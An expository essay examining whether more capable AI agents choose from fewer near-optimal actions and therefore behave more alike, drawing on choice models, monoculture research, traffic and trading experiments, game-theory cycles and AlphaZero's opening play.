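# Why more capable AI agents may choose from fewer good actions and behave more alike

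## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

AI agents are programs that choose actions and carry them out on someone's behalf, for instance by placing trades or writing software. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. As more of these agents work in the same markets and on the same roads, it matters whether they act alike, because agents that all make the same choice at once can jam a road or move a price instead of spreading out over the available options.

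One argument holds that agents will act more alike as they improve. The better an agent is at achieving its goals, the fewer actions are good enough for it, so agents in the same position choose from the same few actions. Even two agents from rival companies, with different code and training, should converge, for much the same reason that two competent accountants arrive at the same tax bill.

### The terms

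An *agent* is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, including a program, a commuter or a firm. Its *objective* is what it tries to maximise, expressed as a number for each outcome. For a commuter in a hurry, that number might be minus the travel time. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, which gives a probability to each action in each situation, such as taking the motorway nine times in ten when it is dry and one time in ten when it snows. *Capability* is how well an agent achieves what testers ask of it across many tasks. An agent can score well on this broad measure without being especially good at any one objective.

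The *near-optimal set* contains the actions whose value is within a stated tolerance of the best action's value. Suppose four routes to work take 30, 32, 41 and 55 minutes. With a tolerance of 15 minutes, the set contains three routes. With a tolerance of five minutes it contains two, and with a tolerance of one minute it contains only the fastest.

### The argument step by step

Each step in the argument has a premise that is easy to miss.

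1. Several agents face the same situation. "Same" has to cover everything that bears on the choice, including what each agent knows and where it starts from. Two commuters from different suburbs do not face the same choice of roads. One agent's choice must also leave the others' best choices alone, which is false wherever crowding matters.

2. A better optimiser accepts smaller losses. This takes for granted that the agent has an objective, and a stable one, so that "loss" means something. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that language-model agents have no explicitly represented objective function and tend to show many of the cognitive biases of the people who wrote their training text. The step also slides from general capability to skill at one particular objective. A model can climb the benchmarks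 without getting any better at choosing roads.

3. Fewer actions pass. With a fixed menu of actions and fixed values this is close to arithmetic, since a smaller tolerance can never let more actions in. It may let in just as many, though. Two equally fast roads both pass, however strict the driver. Nor does the menu always stay fixed, because a better agent may know of routes that a weaker one never considered.

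4. Agents with similar objectives choose from the same few actions. The catch is in "similar", which has to mean close in comparison with the tolerance. Suppose the 30-minute route has a toll, and a second driver dislikes the toll as much as five extra minutes on the road. At a tolerance of fifteen minutes both drivers accept the same three routes. At a tolerance of one minute, the driver who cares only about time accepts nothing but the toll road, and the other accepts nothing but the 32-minute route. Better optimisation has turned possible agreement into certain disagreement.

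5. Their behaviour becomes correlated. Choosing from the same short list is not yet choosing the same item. If two roads remain and each driver tosses a coin, they will agree half the time, and neither choice will carry any information about the other. Such a coin is a case of *private randomness*, chance that one agent uses in choosing and that is independent of the other agents' chance. So the agents must have no ties left to break, or must break them alike. The best action must also change as the situation changes, or there will be no variation to correlate.

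The most secure step in the argument is that the set of good actions shrinks. The main doubts are whether greater capability means smaller losses on some objective, and whether the agents' objectives are similar enough for their sets of good actions to overlap. Experiments can address the first doubt, while the second depends partly on who deploys the agents and for what.

### Three ways of being alike

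"Acting alike" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Suppose two drivers can each use a motorway or an old road.

Two drivers' *agreement rate* is the share of mornings on which they take the same action, such as both taking the motorway. They show *correlated behaviour* if their actions vary together as the situation changes, for example if both move to the old road when it rains and return to the motorway when it clears. Two drivers who take the motorway every day agree perfectly but show no correlation, because their choices never vary. Behaviour can also be correlated without agreement. If one driver normally leaves at seven and the other at eight, and both leave twenty minutes earlier in bad weather, they never leave at the same time but respond to the weather identically. The drivers have *correlated errors* if they make the same mistake on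 the same mornings, such as taking the motorway when it is the slower road, more often than independent drivers would.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, produced all of these in one experiment with AI commuters. Fifty agents, all running the same GPT model, chose each day between two identical roads that became slower as more agents used them. When the agents knew only their own recent travel times, almost all of them changed roads every morning and the jam moved with them, a nearly pure case of correlated behaviour. In a second condition, the agents received a daily message naming the emptier road but warning that many drivers were likely to switch to it. About 96% of the agents then used the same road and rarely switched. Travel times averaged 96 minutes in the first condition and 95 in the second, compared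 with 60 for an even split.

Staying on the same road was also a shared mistake. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching while the others stayed. Near-total agreement therefore doesn't prove that agents have found the best action, since almost all of these agents had settled on a bad one.

Skill can also produce agreement between agents that have no connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) explain the arithmetic in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9), because both will be right on that share. For two models at 50%, the minimum is 25%. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise with capability even if nothing links the models. To detect a link, a researcher must assume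 a *null model* of how often independent agents would agree, and count only the agreement above that level.

The optimality argument predicts fairly directly that capable agents will take the same action, and it predicts correlated behaviour wherever the best action changes with circumstances. It does not account for correlated errors, because agents that have all found the best action have no errors to share. If capable agents do share mistakes, something other than optimality must explain it.

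### Other causes of sameness

Similar behaviour has at least three other possible causes, and the most obvious is a common model. Developers often build many agents on one model or on parts of one, and such agents inherit its habits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents on the same underlying model that came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The name of a branch or the title of a practice story makes hardly any difference to the result, so the near-optimal set was enormous, and optimisation cannot explain why the agents converged.

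Shared training data can have a similar effect on models that share no parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of sharing training data and of sharing a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The study divided the rate at which every model in a group failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed people independently. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model did not always raise it, and the result depended on the method of adaptation. Training only a simple classifier on top of the foundation model led to more uniform outcomes than retraining the model itself.

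Agents may also copy one another. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, sellers with no way to talk to each other matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A seller can do this without working out the best price, as long as it can see someone else's. But copying is hard to separate from choosing the best action, because matching a rival's price may itself be the profitable move.

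In principle, we can tell the causes of similar behavior apart. If agents behave alike because each is finding the best action, then agents developed separately should become more alike as they improve, mainly where one action is clearly better than the rest. If they behave alike because they share models or training data, they should also make the same mistakes and the same choices when the choice doesn't matter. If they are copying each other, the similarity should fade once they can no longer see each other's choices. In practice, the causes are hard to separate because the most capable models come from a few companies that train on much of the same text.

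### Where the idea came from

Most of the literature behind the argument is about shared components, and only a little is about optimality. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave the field its standard definition of *monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Later writers widened it to cover algorithms that are merely alike. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates, and each can use its own private ranking or buy a more accurate one from a single vendor. Buying can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires than if they had used their own rankings. The firms are alike because they bought the same ranking, but the model also contains a version of the optimality idea. As the model's accuracy parameter grows, any ranking approaches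 the true order of the candidates, so two very accurate rankings would coincide even if the firms had produced them independently.

Bommasani and colleagues focus on what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, but they also briefly make a point close to the optimality argument, that human hiring managers would have reason to interview the same people if every company had identical needs. They add that needs differ and that a résumé is an imperfect guide to success in a job, so managers' choices remain varied.

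The closest early statement of the optimality route comes from Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*. They study companies that compete for users by offering predictions. Unlike the two accounts just described, theirs holds that monoculture can arise without a common algorithm, as a by-product of better data representations (the features from which a company predicts). In one of their examples, three providers guess a yes-or-no label that is "yes" for 60% of users. With no information about individual users, two providers say "yes" and the third says "no", because saying "no" alone wins it 40% of users, while agreeing with the others would win it only a third. Every user then has a provider that is right. With better information, the providers can identify a half of the population in which 80% are "yes". All three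 now say "yes" for those users, since a provider that said "no" would win only 20% of them. The lowest error rate that a single provider could achieve falls from 40% to 30%, but the share of users for whom every provider is wrong rises from zero to 10%.

That result is good evidence that the mechanism can work in theory. It does not isolate the effect of optimality, however, because all the providers in the model have the same data and choose from the same range of predictors.

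By 2020, people who work on AI risk were discussing a related economic argument. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing system, and those that build their own will repeat a recipe that has already worked. People mainly worried about whether all the resulting systems would share the same flaws in their goals. They did not consider how many actions are good enough for a skilled agent.

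Two later surveys of risks also focus on common origins. Anwar and colleagues trace correlated failures to the expense of training, which leaves many deployed systems with similar or identical learned components, and they cite attacks that bypass one model's safeguards and then work on others. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise cite the small number of underlying models, along with the large overlap in training data and the possibility of models learning from other models' output.

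In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) propose that more capable language models behave more alike, and they report such a trend among simulated traders. But they attribute this to shared training and architectures. Richer reasoning over overlapping data may lead models to the same underlying features, they suggest, or training towards answers people prefer may push models towards a common style of response. They do not decide between these explanations. Their capability scores come from general tests and do not measure trading skill. They also look for correlation only in what remains of each trade after removing the model's response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. If the traders were converging because each had found the right trade, much of that convergence would be in the part removed, although the remainder can include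 sensible reactions to other things, such as limits on what a trader may hold.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) draws on work by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Ross and colleagues. It moves the question to a game in which the players on the less crowded side win, so a move stops being the best one as soon as most players find it.

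## How better optimisation shrinks the set of good actions

Suppose for now that each action has a fixed value, which does not depend on how many other agents choose it. Write V(a) for the value of action a, and M for the value of the best one. With a tolerance of ε, the near-optimal set is then:

G(ε) = {a : V(a) ≥ M − ε}

An action that is within a small tolerance of the best is also within any larger tolerance, so the set of good actions for a small tolerance lies inside the set for every larger one. Energy planners express the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest cost. *ORACLE* (2025), which presents a method for exploring energy-system designs, defines a design as near-optimal if it meets all the constraints and costs at most (1 + ε) times as much as the cheapest.

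If four actions are worth 10, 9, 8 and 5, all four pass at a tolerance of 5, three pass at 2, two pass at 1, and only the best passes below 1. Two agents that each pick evenly at random from the passing actions would choose the same action 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the time, respectively.

Real agents don't work with a sharp cut-off, though. They make mistakes, and they make small ones more often than large ones.

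### A rule for imperfect choice

The usual way to describe such an agent is the exponential choice rule:

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / (the sum of exp(V(b)/τ) over all actions b)

Here τ stands for imprecision. The agent is exp(−d/τ) times as likely to choose an action worth d less than the best as it is to choose the best. This ratio is 37% when d equals τ and 5% when d equals 3τ, so τ acts as a soft version of the tolerance. When τ is very large, the agent chooses almost evenly among the actions, and as τ approaches zero, it nearly always takes the best one.

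The rule began as a way to describe how people choose. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to psychologists who asked subjects which of two lights or two sounds was more intense, and found that the answers were more random when the difference was small. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the economic version, recalls that his own work on it began with a problem about selecting highway routes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the approach to game theory. Game theorists usually write the rule with a precision parameter, λ, equal to 1/τ.

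τ can also be understood as a measure of the error in an agent's value estimates. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each action with an independent random error and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the exponential rule describes its choices exactly. The errors then have a variance of π²τ²/6, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) sets out, and a standard deviation of about 1.28τ, so lowering τ amounts to estimating values more accurately.

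Two independent agents with the same τ agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared choice probabilities. At τ = 1, for instance, that is 0.662² + 0.244² + 0.090² + 0.004², or about 0.51. For the four actions above:

| τ | Picks 10 | Picks 9 | Picks 8 | Picks 5 | Average loss | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 29% | 23% | 13% | 1.40 | 28% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.45 | 51% |
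| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% | almost never | 0.02 | 96% |

If the set of available actions is fixed, lowering τ never reduces agreement under this rule, because it moves probability from worse actions to better ones, which were already more likely to be chosen.

Greater capability may not mean a lower τ. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes a general view among game theorists that precision should rise with experience, as players get better at judging how each action performs. But Goeree and colleagues point out that the randomness in people's choices can come from either limited rationality or variables the observer cannot see, and that economists more often have the latter in mind. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) treats the random term as the part of a person's utility that the researcher does not know. A driver who looks erratic may be choosing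 perfectly well according to preferences that nobody recorded. Such a driver has no mistakes to remove, so greater skill will not bring the driver's choices closer to anyone else's. A value of τ estimated from behaviour reflects both mistakes and differences in objective, and only the mistakes should shrink with skill.

The "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, challenges the argument more directly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this idea in AI models. It splits their error into squared bias (a consistent tendency towards particular wrong answers) and variance (inconsistency), and measures incoherence as variance's share of the total. Incoherence can therefore rise even as variance falls. If squared bias dropped from 3 to 0.1 and variance from 1 to 0.4, incoherence would rise from 25% to 80%. Agreement depends on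 the amount of variance, so the theory challenges the argument only where variance itself grows.

### Ties and flat optima

If the second action's value rises from 9 to 10, two actions tie for best. Agreement is then 28% at τ = 5, 44% at τ = 1 and 50% at τ = 0.25, and lowering τ further does not raise it. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* shows that, in general, the rule divides all the probability equally among the tied options as the noise vanishes. If k options tie for best, two independent agents therefore agree at most one time in k, however well they optimise.

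However, the even split comes from the exponential rule, not from optimisation itself. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that a perfect optimiser's best response can be a set of actions, whereas the exponential rule always gives a single distribution. When only equally good actions remain, their values don't determine which one an agent takes, so agreement between two agents depends on how each habitually breaks ties. They will always agree if both take the first option on the list, but never if one takes the first and the other takes the last.

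Near-ties reduce agreement almost as much. If the second action is worth 9.9, agents at τ = 0.25 agree only 52% of the time, compared with 96% in the original example. To get back to 96%, they would need a τ of about 0.025, which is ten times more precise. Each agent would gain only about 0.04 in average value, on a best action worth 10, so pressure to do well gives it very little reason to become that precise. How precise agents must be to agree therefore depends on the gap between the best action and the runner-up.

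Many real problems are flat in this way. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) found that the cheapest fully renewable electricity system for Europe would cost €246 billion a year. They then allowed costs to rise by between 0.5% and 10% and calculated the most and least of each technology a design could include. With a 0.5% increase, onshore wind capacity could be about 200 gigawatts higher or lower, and offshore wind about 150. With a 4% increase, a design could leave out onshore wind.

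The set necessarily shrank as the tolerance fell, but it was still enormous when designs had to be within half a percent of the cheapest. That margin is surely smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the price of a wind turbine decades ahead. Two excellent planners could produce very different maps, but they would agree on the broad outline, because every design within 10% of the cheapest included more than 500 gigawatts of wind, some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement.

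When actions vary continuously, infinitely many are acceptable at any tolerance above zero, so we measure the width of the acceptable range instead of counting them. This range can narrow slowly as the tolerance shrinks. Near a smooth peak, value falls with the square of the distance from the best action, so cutting the tolerance to a hundredth narrows the range only to a tenth.

### From agreement to correlation

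If two agents with τ = 0.25 face the original four actions every morning, with the same values each time, they agree on 96% of mornings. Yet their choices show no correlation, like those of the two drivers who always take the motorway. On the rare mornings when one agent takes the action worth 9, the other still has a 98% probability of taking the best action, just as on any other morning.

Suppose instead that the values are shuffled among the actions each morning, so that each action is equally often the best. The agents still agree on 96% of mornings. But each agent now uses every action a quarter of the time, so two of them would agree only 25% of the time if their values were shuffled independently. The other 71 percentage points of agreement come from responding to the same changes. Agents with τ = 5 agree 28% of the time, only 3 points above the 25% expected with independent shuffles,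 so hardly any of their agreement comes from responding to the same changes.

For actions that are amounts, such as how many shares to buy or when to leave home, the same idea takes a simpler form. Let each agent's action be the best response to the situation plus some noise of its own:

action = signal + noise

The signal is the best response, which varies from one situation to the next and is the same for both agents. The noise is independent between them. Whatever makes their actions move together must come from the signal, so the covariance of the two actions is the signal's variance. Each agent's own variance is that of the signal plus that of the noise. Dividing the covariance by this total gives

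correlation = Var(signal) / (Var(signal) + Var(noise))

If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The correlation rises to 0.5 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.8 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. For two commuters whose best departure time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the correlation is 0.2 if each typically misjudges that time by twenty minutes, and 0.8 if each typically misjudges it by five.

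The correlation depends as much on the variance of the signal as on skill. If the best departure time hardly changes, with a signal variance of 0.01, the same skilled commuters show a correlation of only 0.04. They leave at nearly the same time every day, and the little variation that remains is mostly their own noise.

The formula also shows why the argument predicts correlated behaviour but not correlated errors. An agent's error is its action minus the best response. The two agents' errors are independent by assumption, so reducing the noise level from 2 to 0.5 through better optimisation makes the errors smaller but leaves their correlation at zero.

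For two agents' errors to be correlated, the agents must share a flaw. Suppose that flaw has a variance of 0.25. When each agent's private noise has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between their errors is about 0.06. When that standard deviation falls to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.5. Improvement can therefore expose a common flaw by removing the private mistakes around it. The study of simulated traders by Ross and colleagues showed that independence is not a safe assumption for language models.

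Independent agents can often make the same mistake. Under the exponential rule at τ = 1, two independent agents that both miss the best action pick the same wrong one 59% of the time, because each is most likely to choose the near-miss worth 9. A null model in which all three wrong actions are equally likely would predict 33%, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the agents were linked.

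### What has to hold

The rise in agreement and correlation depends on four conditions. There must be a single best action, and its lead over the runner-up must be large compared with τ.

The agents must also have the same options. If one agent can use all four actions and another can use all but the best, they agree less often as they get better at optimising. They agree about 24% of the time at τ = 5 but about 2% at τ = 0.25, because by then the first nearly always chooses the action worth 10 and the second the action worth 9.

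The environment must be fixed, in the sense that the values do not respond to the agents' own choices.

Finally, the agents need a common objective. If their objectives differ enough that their best responses have a correlation of only 0.3, removing all noise will raise the correlation between their actions only to 0.3.

### More capable agents find more options

The main objection to the argument is that it holds the agent's options fixed while the agent improves. Being more capable partly means being able to think of more things to do. A novice cook may know three chicken dishes worth serving, while a good cook knows fifty better ones.

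A small example shows how this can reverse the result. A weak agent knows four actions, worth 10, 9, 8 and 5, and accepts a loss of up to 2, so three actions pass. A stronger agent accepts a loss of only 1 but has discovered five new actions, worth 12, 11.8, 11.7, 11.5 and 11.2. All five pass, and none of the old ones do. The tolerance has halved and the worst acceptable action has improved from 8 to 11.2, yet the near-optimal set has grown from three to five. Agreement also falls under the exponential rule, where two weak agents with τ = 1 choose the same action 51% of the time and two strong ones with τ = 0.5 do so 24% of the time.

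How common this is depends on how the values of the new options are spread. Daly (2025), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, works out how many of n random values lie within a distance a of the largest. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average of na − aⁿ other values fall within that distance. With 10 options and a tolerance of 0.1, about one other option is close enough to the best. With 1,000 options and a tolerance of 0.01, about ten are, so the agent has ten times as many alternatives to the best action even though its tolerance is ten times stricter.

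With Gumbel-distributed values, by contrast, the expected number of other options within a tolerance a of the best approaches eᵃ − 1 as the number of options grows. This limit is about 1.7 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.1 at a tolerance of 0.1. Searching further still raises the value of the best option, but it doesn't keep adding options close to the best. The number of good options therefore depends on how strict the agent is, and the original argument still holds.

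Sabhapandit and Majumdar, in *Density of near-extreme events*, explain the difference by how quickly very high values become rare. Adding options brings the highest values closer together if such values become rare faster than an exponential curve, and widens the gap between the best and the second best if they become rare more slowly. The crowding can be slow. For values on a bell curve, going from a hundred options to a million shrinks the typical gap between the best and the second best by only about two fifths.

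The objection is strong when actions can only be so good and many come close to that limit, as with a report that needs only to be clear and correct. It is weak when an occasional discovery is far better than everything else, provided that all the agents make the same discovery. If they search separately and find different things, they no longer choose from the same options, and greater precision makes each agent choose its own discovery more consistently. These calculations also treat the options as independent. A real search often finds several variants of one good idea, which puts even more options close to the best one.

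Some evidence suggests that capability adds options in practice. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test, and two valid programs as different if their outputs differed on at least one test. Larger models produced slightly more distinct valid programs than smaller ones from the same family, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Models trained further on human preferences also produced more distinct valid programs than models trained only to imitate example answers, but their valid programs were more repetitive.

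The standard in that experiment was low and fixed, since a program only had to run. The result shows that more options met this standard, which is easier than for more options to stay close to the best one as the best improves. The experiment also measured variety within one model's output, and two models with equally varied outputs could still produce the same ones most often.

### Many routes to one outcome

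Most agents take a long series of actions, and many different series can end in the same place. A driver who has to go five blocks east and five blocks north through a city grid has 252 shortest routes. If every block takes the same time, two perfect drivers who each pick one of those routes at random will choose the same one about 0.4% of the time, but they will always reach the same corner in the same time.

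Two agents are less likely to match on every step of a longer task, even when each step has a clear best action. If they have a 96% chance of agreeing on each step, independent of the other steps, they will match on all steps of a twenty-step task only 44% of the time.

There is a similar gap between method and result in programs. Shypula and colleagues measured the structure of programs separately from what the programs computed. They found that preference training made the structure less varied but increased the variety of valid results, so comparing the code alone would have missed that increase.

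An agreement rate therefore depends on what counts as one action, and the exponential rule is especially sensitive to this. Under the rule, the relative odds of two actions never depend on which other actions are available, a property that Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". For example, if we list the best of the original four actions twice at τ = 0.25, as the motorway's left lane and its right lane, measured agreement drops from 96% to 49%, even though both entries are the same route.

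The right level of detail for comparing actions depends on the harm in question. Traffic jams depend on which streets drivers take, and the 252 routes would spread the drivers out. They would still compete for parking, which depends on their destination, because they all want a space at the same corner.

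## What strong play in games shows about variety of strategy

Competitive games offer a direct test of whether skill narrows choice, because every player is trying to win and the results measure how good they are. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

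Ranking players on one scale works if skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock, paper, scissors breaks this rule because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. The three form a *cycle*, so none is the best. Most games have both transitive skill and cycles. For example, three club chess players might beat one another in a cycle because of their styles, yet all lose to a grandmaster.

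### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are common among middling strategies and rare among the best and the worst. A diagram that stacks a game's strategies by strength, and uses width to show the amount of cycling at each level, looks like a spinning top with a wide middle and a narrow tip.

Part of the case is a proof that long cycles of strategies exist, which uses players' early moves as a code. Suppose a hundred strategies each begin with a different sequence of harmless moves. Each player can then identify the opponent's strategy and look up in a fixed table whether to win or lose on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all hundred strategies, as long as both results are still possible after these opening moves. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, and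 Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

Strategies that lose on purpose are not strong, so these cycles occur well below the top level of play. The proof doesn't rule out other cycles among the best players, so the study relies on measurement to check for them.

Czarnecki and colleagues created about a thousand computer players for each of eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and 3×3 and 4×4 Go. Some players searched a fixed number of moves ahead, from zero to nine, and moved at random if the search did not reach the end of the game. Others ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations before each move. Some players tried to lose. Each player had 50 versions with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). A ninth set of results came from 900 agents in the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II.

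The paper measures cycling with *Nash clustering*. This method finds a mixture of strategies that no strategy in the pool can beat on average, puts the members of that mixture in the first cluster, removes them from the pool and repeats. Rock, paper, scissors gives one cluster of three, while a purely transitive game gives clusters of one. In all nine cases, the largest clusters contained strategies of middling strength.

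Some games that theorists invented had a different shape. In Blotto, for example, two players secretly divide units among several fields, and the player with more units on a field wins it. An opponent can beat any predictable division, so better players have to choose randomly among more divisions, and the clusters of strategies get larger as strength increases.

The way the researchers built the pool probably made the tip narrower. Their weaker search programs differed from one another because they moved at random when the search ran out. In tic-tac-toe, a nine-move search always reaches the end of the game, so all 50 versions of that program play identically whatever their random seed, and the researchers removed duplicates. There are many ways to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but this method would find few of them. The researchers caution that the AlphaStar result describes the agents its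 training produced more than StarCraft itself.

### Cycles among human chess players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the website Lichess for 2013 to 2020 and added games from another chess server. They divided players into rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. One band "beat" another if its players scored better on average when the two met. Nash clusters and three-way cycles both peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side.

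Most players are also in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many counter-strategies. However, their method could also explain why the number of players and the number of counter-strategies peak in the same range.

One problem is that chance can produce apparent cycles. Suppose three bands are spaced 10 Elo points apart, each pair has played 100 games without draws, and the Elo formula is exactly right. There is then no true cycle, but one would appear in the results about 17% of the time. A 10-point advantage raises the expected score by only 1.4 percentage points, while chance typically moves a 100-game score by five percentage points.

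Missing data could also lower the count of cycles near the top of the rating scale. When players from two rating bands had never met, the study filled the gap with the Elo formula's prediction, which cannot produce a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. A band at the top also has close rivals only below it, so it has fewer chances to be part of a cycle. For both reasons, the count could fall even if the best players had styles as varied as everyone else's.

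*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) compares individual players in Lichess games between people rated at least 2400 and people rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. In StarCraft, the results remained less transitive even among pairs with more than 200 games. Some apparent cycles in chess are therefore probably noise. But the spinning top already predicts few cycles among players this strong, so the chess result is weak evidence about players rated 1500.

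Some cycles are real, though. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs, which can play each other enough times to distinguish a real cycle from noise.

### Fewer cycles, but how many good moves?

Even a perfect count of cycles would not measure the near-optimal set, because cycles depend on who beats whom rather than on which moves are good.

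Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four both had the spinning-top shape, but they differ in how many good first moves a perfect player has. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so they cannot be part of a cycle, yet the first player can safely start on any of the nine squares. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column, as *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) notes.

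Chess may be more like tic-tac-toe, which ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. When AlphaZero had a minute per move instead of a second, more games ended in draws and White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. This fits the common belief that perfect play in chess also leads to a draw. If so, every move that preserves the draw is equally good for a perfect player, so the set of near-optimal moves could be very large. A fallible player still has reason to prefer some of those moves, because they give the opponent more chances to go wrong.

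### What AlphaZero learned to play

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tracked the program's policy entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first moves. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2ᴴ moves. White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained AlphaZero gives them all equal probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, three separate runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven or eight moves.

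Human play, by contrast, became more varied. In recorded games from before 1800, the entropy was 0.33 bits, because almost everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to nearly four equally likely moves. Human players became much stronger over this period, so greater skill came with more variety, as we would expect from the last section's objection about new options.

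The two trends aren't fully comparable. The human figures combine many players, whereas each AlphaZero figure describes a single network, and the earliest human figures come from only 135 games. AlphaZero's training games also included deliberate randomness, so its final entropy probably overstates how varied its play would be in a serious match.

The trend among human players may since have reversed. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of chess players agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made playing styles less diverse. The survey measured players' beliefs, not their play, and any such effect could come from studying with the same programs, whether or not those programs give optimal advice.

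Even after AlphaZero narrowed its choices, many openings remained. Over the first 20 turns (ten by each side), its play was as varied as an even choice among about four moves per turn, compared with about 26 for a player choosing at random from the legal moves. AlphaZero's choices still amount to about 2.6 trillion openings.

The amount of narrowing also depended on the position. The next 20 turns allowed the equivalent of 20 billion continuations if White began with the king's pawn, compared with about 7 trillion if White began with the king's knight. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) similarly uses entropy to separate sequences of forced moves from those with several viable alternatives. If the optimality argument is right, strong players will agree most where the moves are forced.

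AlphaZero also provides some of the best evidence that agents can converge without copying each other or sharing data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which had seen no human games, discovered and often played during training every opening that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. Good players evidently come to favor some of the same openings, however they learned the game.

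### When separate training runs disagree

Where two moves are about equally good, separate runs can settle on different ones. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compared four runs that started from different random seeds. The test position came from the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black usually replies by bringing out the other knight or by challenging the bishop with a pawn. The study sees no major theoretical difference between the two replies. These were the probabilities that each run gave them:

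| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

If each run chose its reply at random with these probabilities, two runs with the same favourite would agree about 80% of the time and two with different favourites about 10%, which averages to about a third over all pairs. Two untrained networks would agree only about 3% of the time, because Black has about 30 legal replies. Training therefore made the runs agree much more often on average, but it also split them into two groups with different favourites.

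The runs had the same objective, design and method of generating data, so chance determined, early in training, which of two good replies each run came to prefer. A run's random start thus works like a private random choice that the agent makes once and then keeps, so copies of a single run would all have the same preference.

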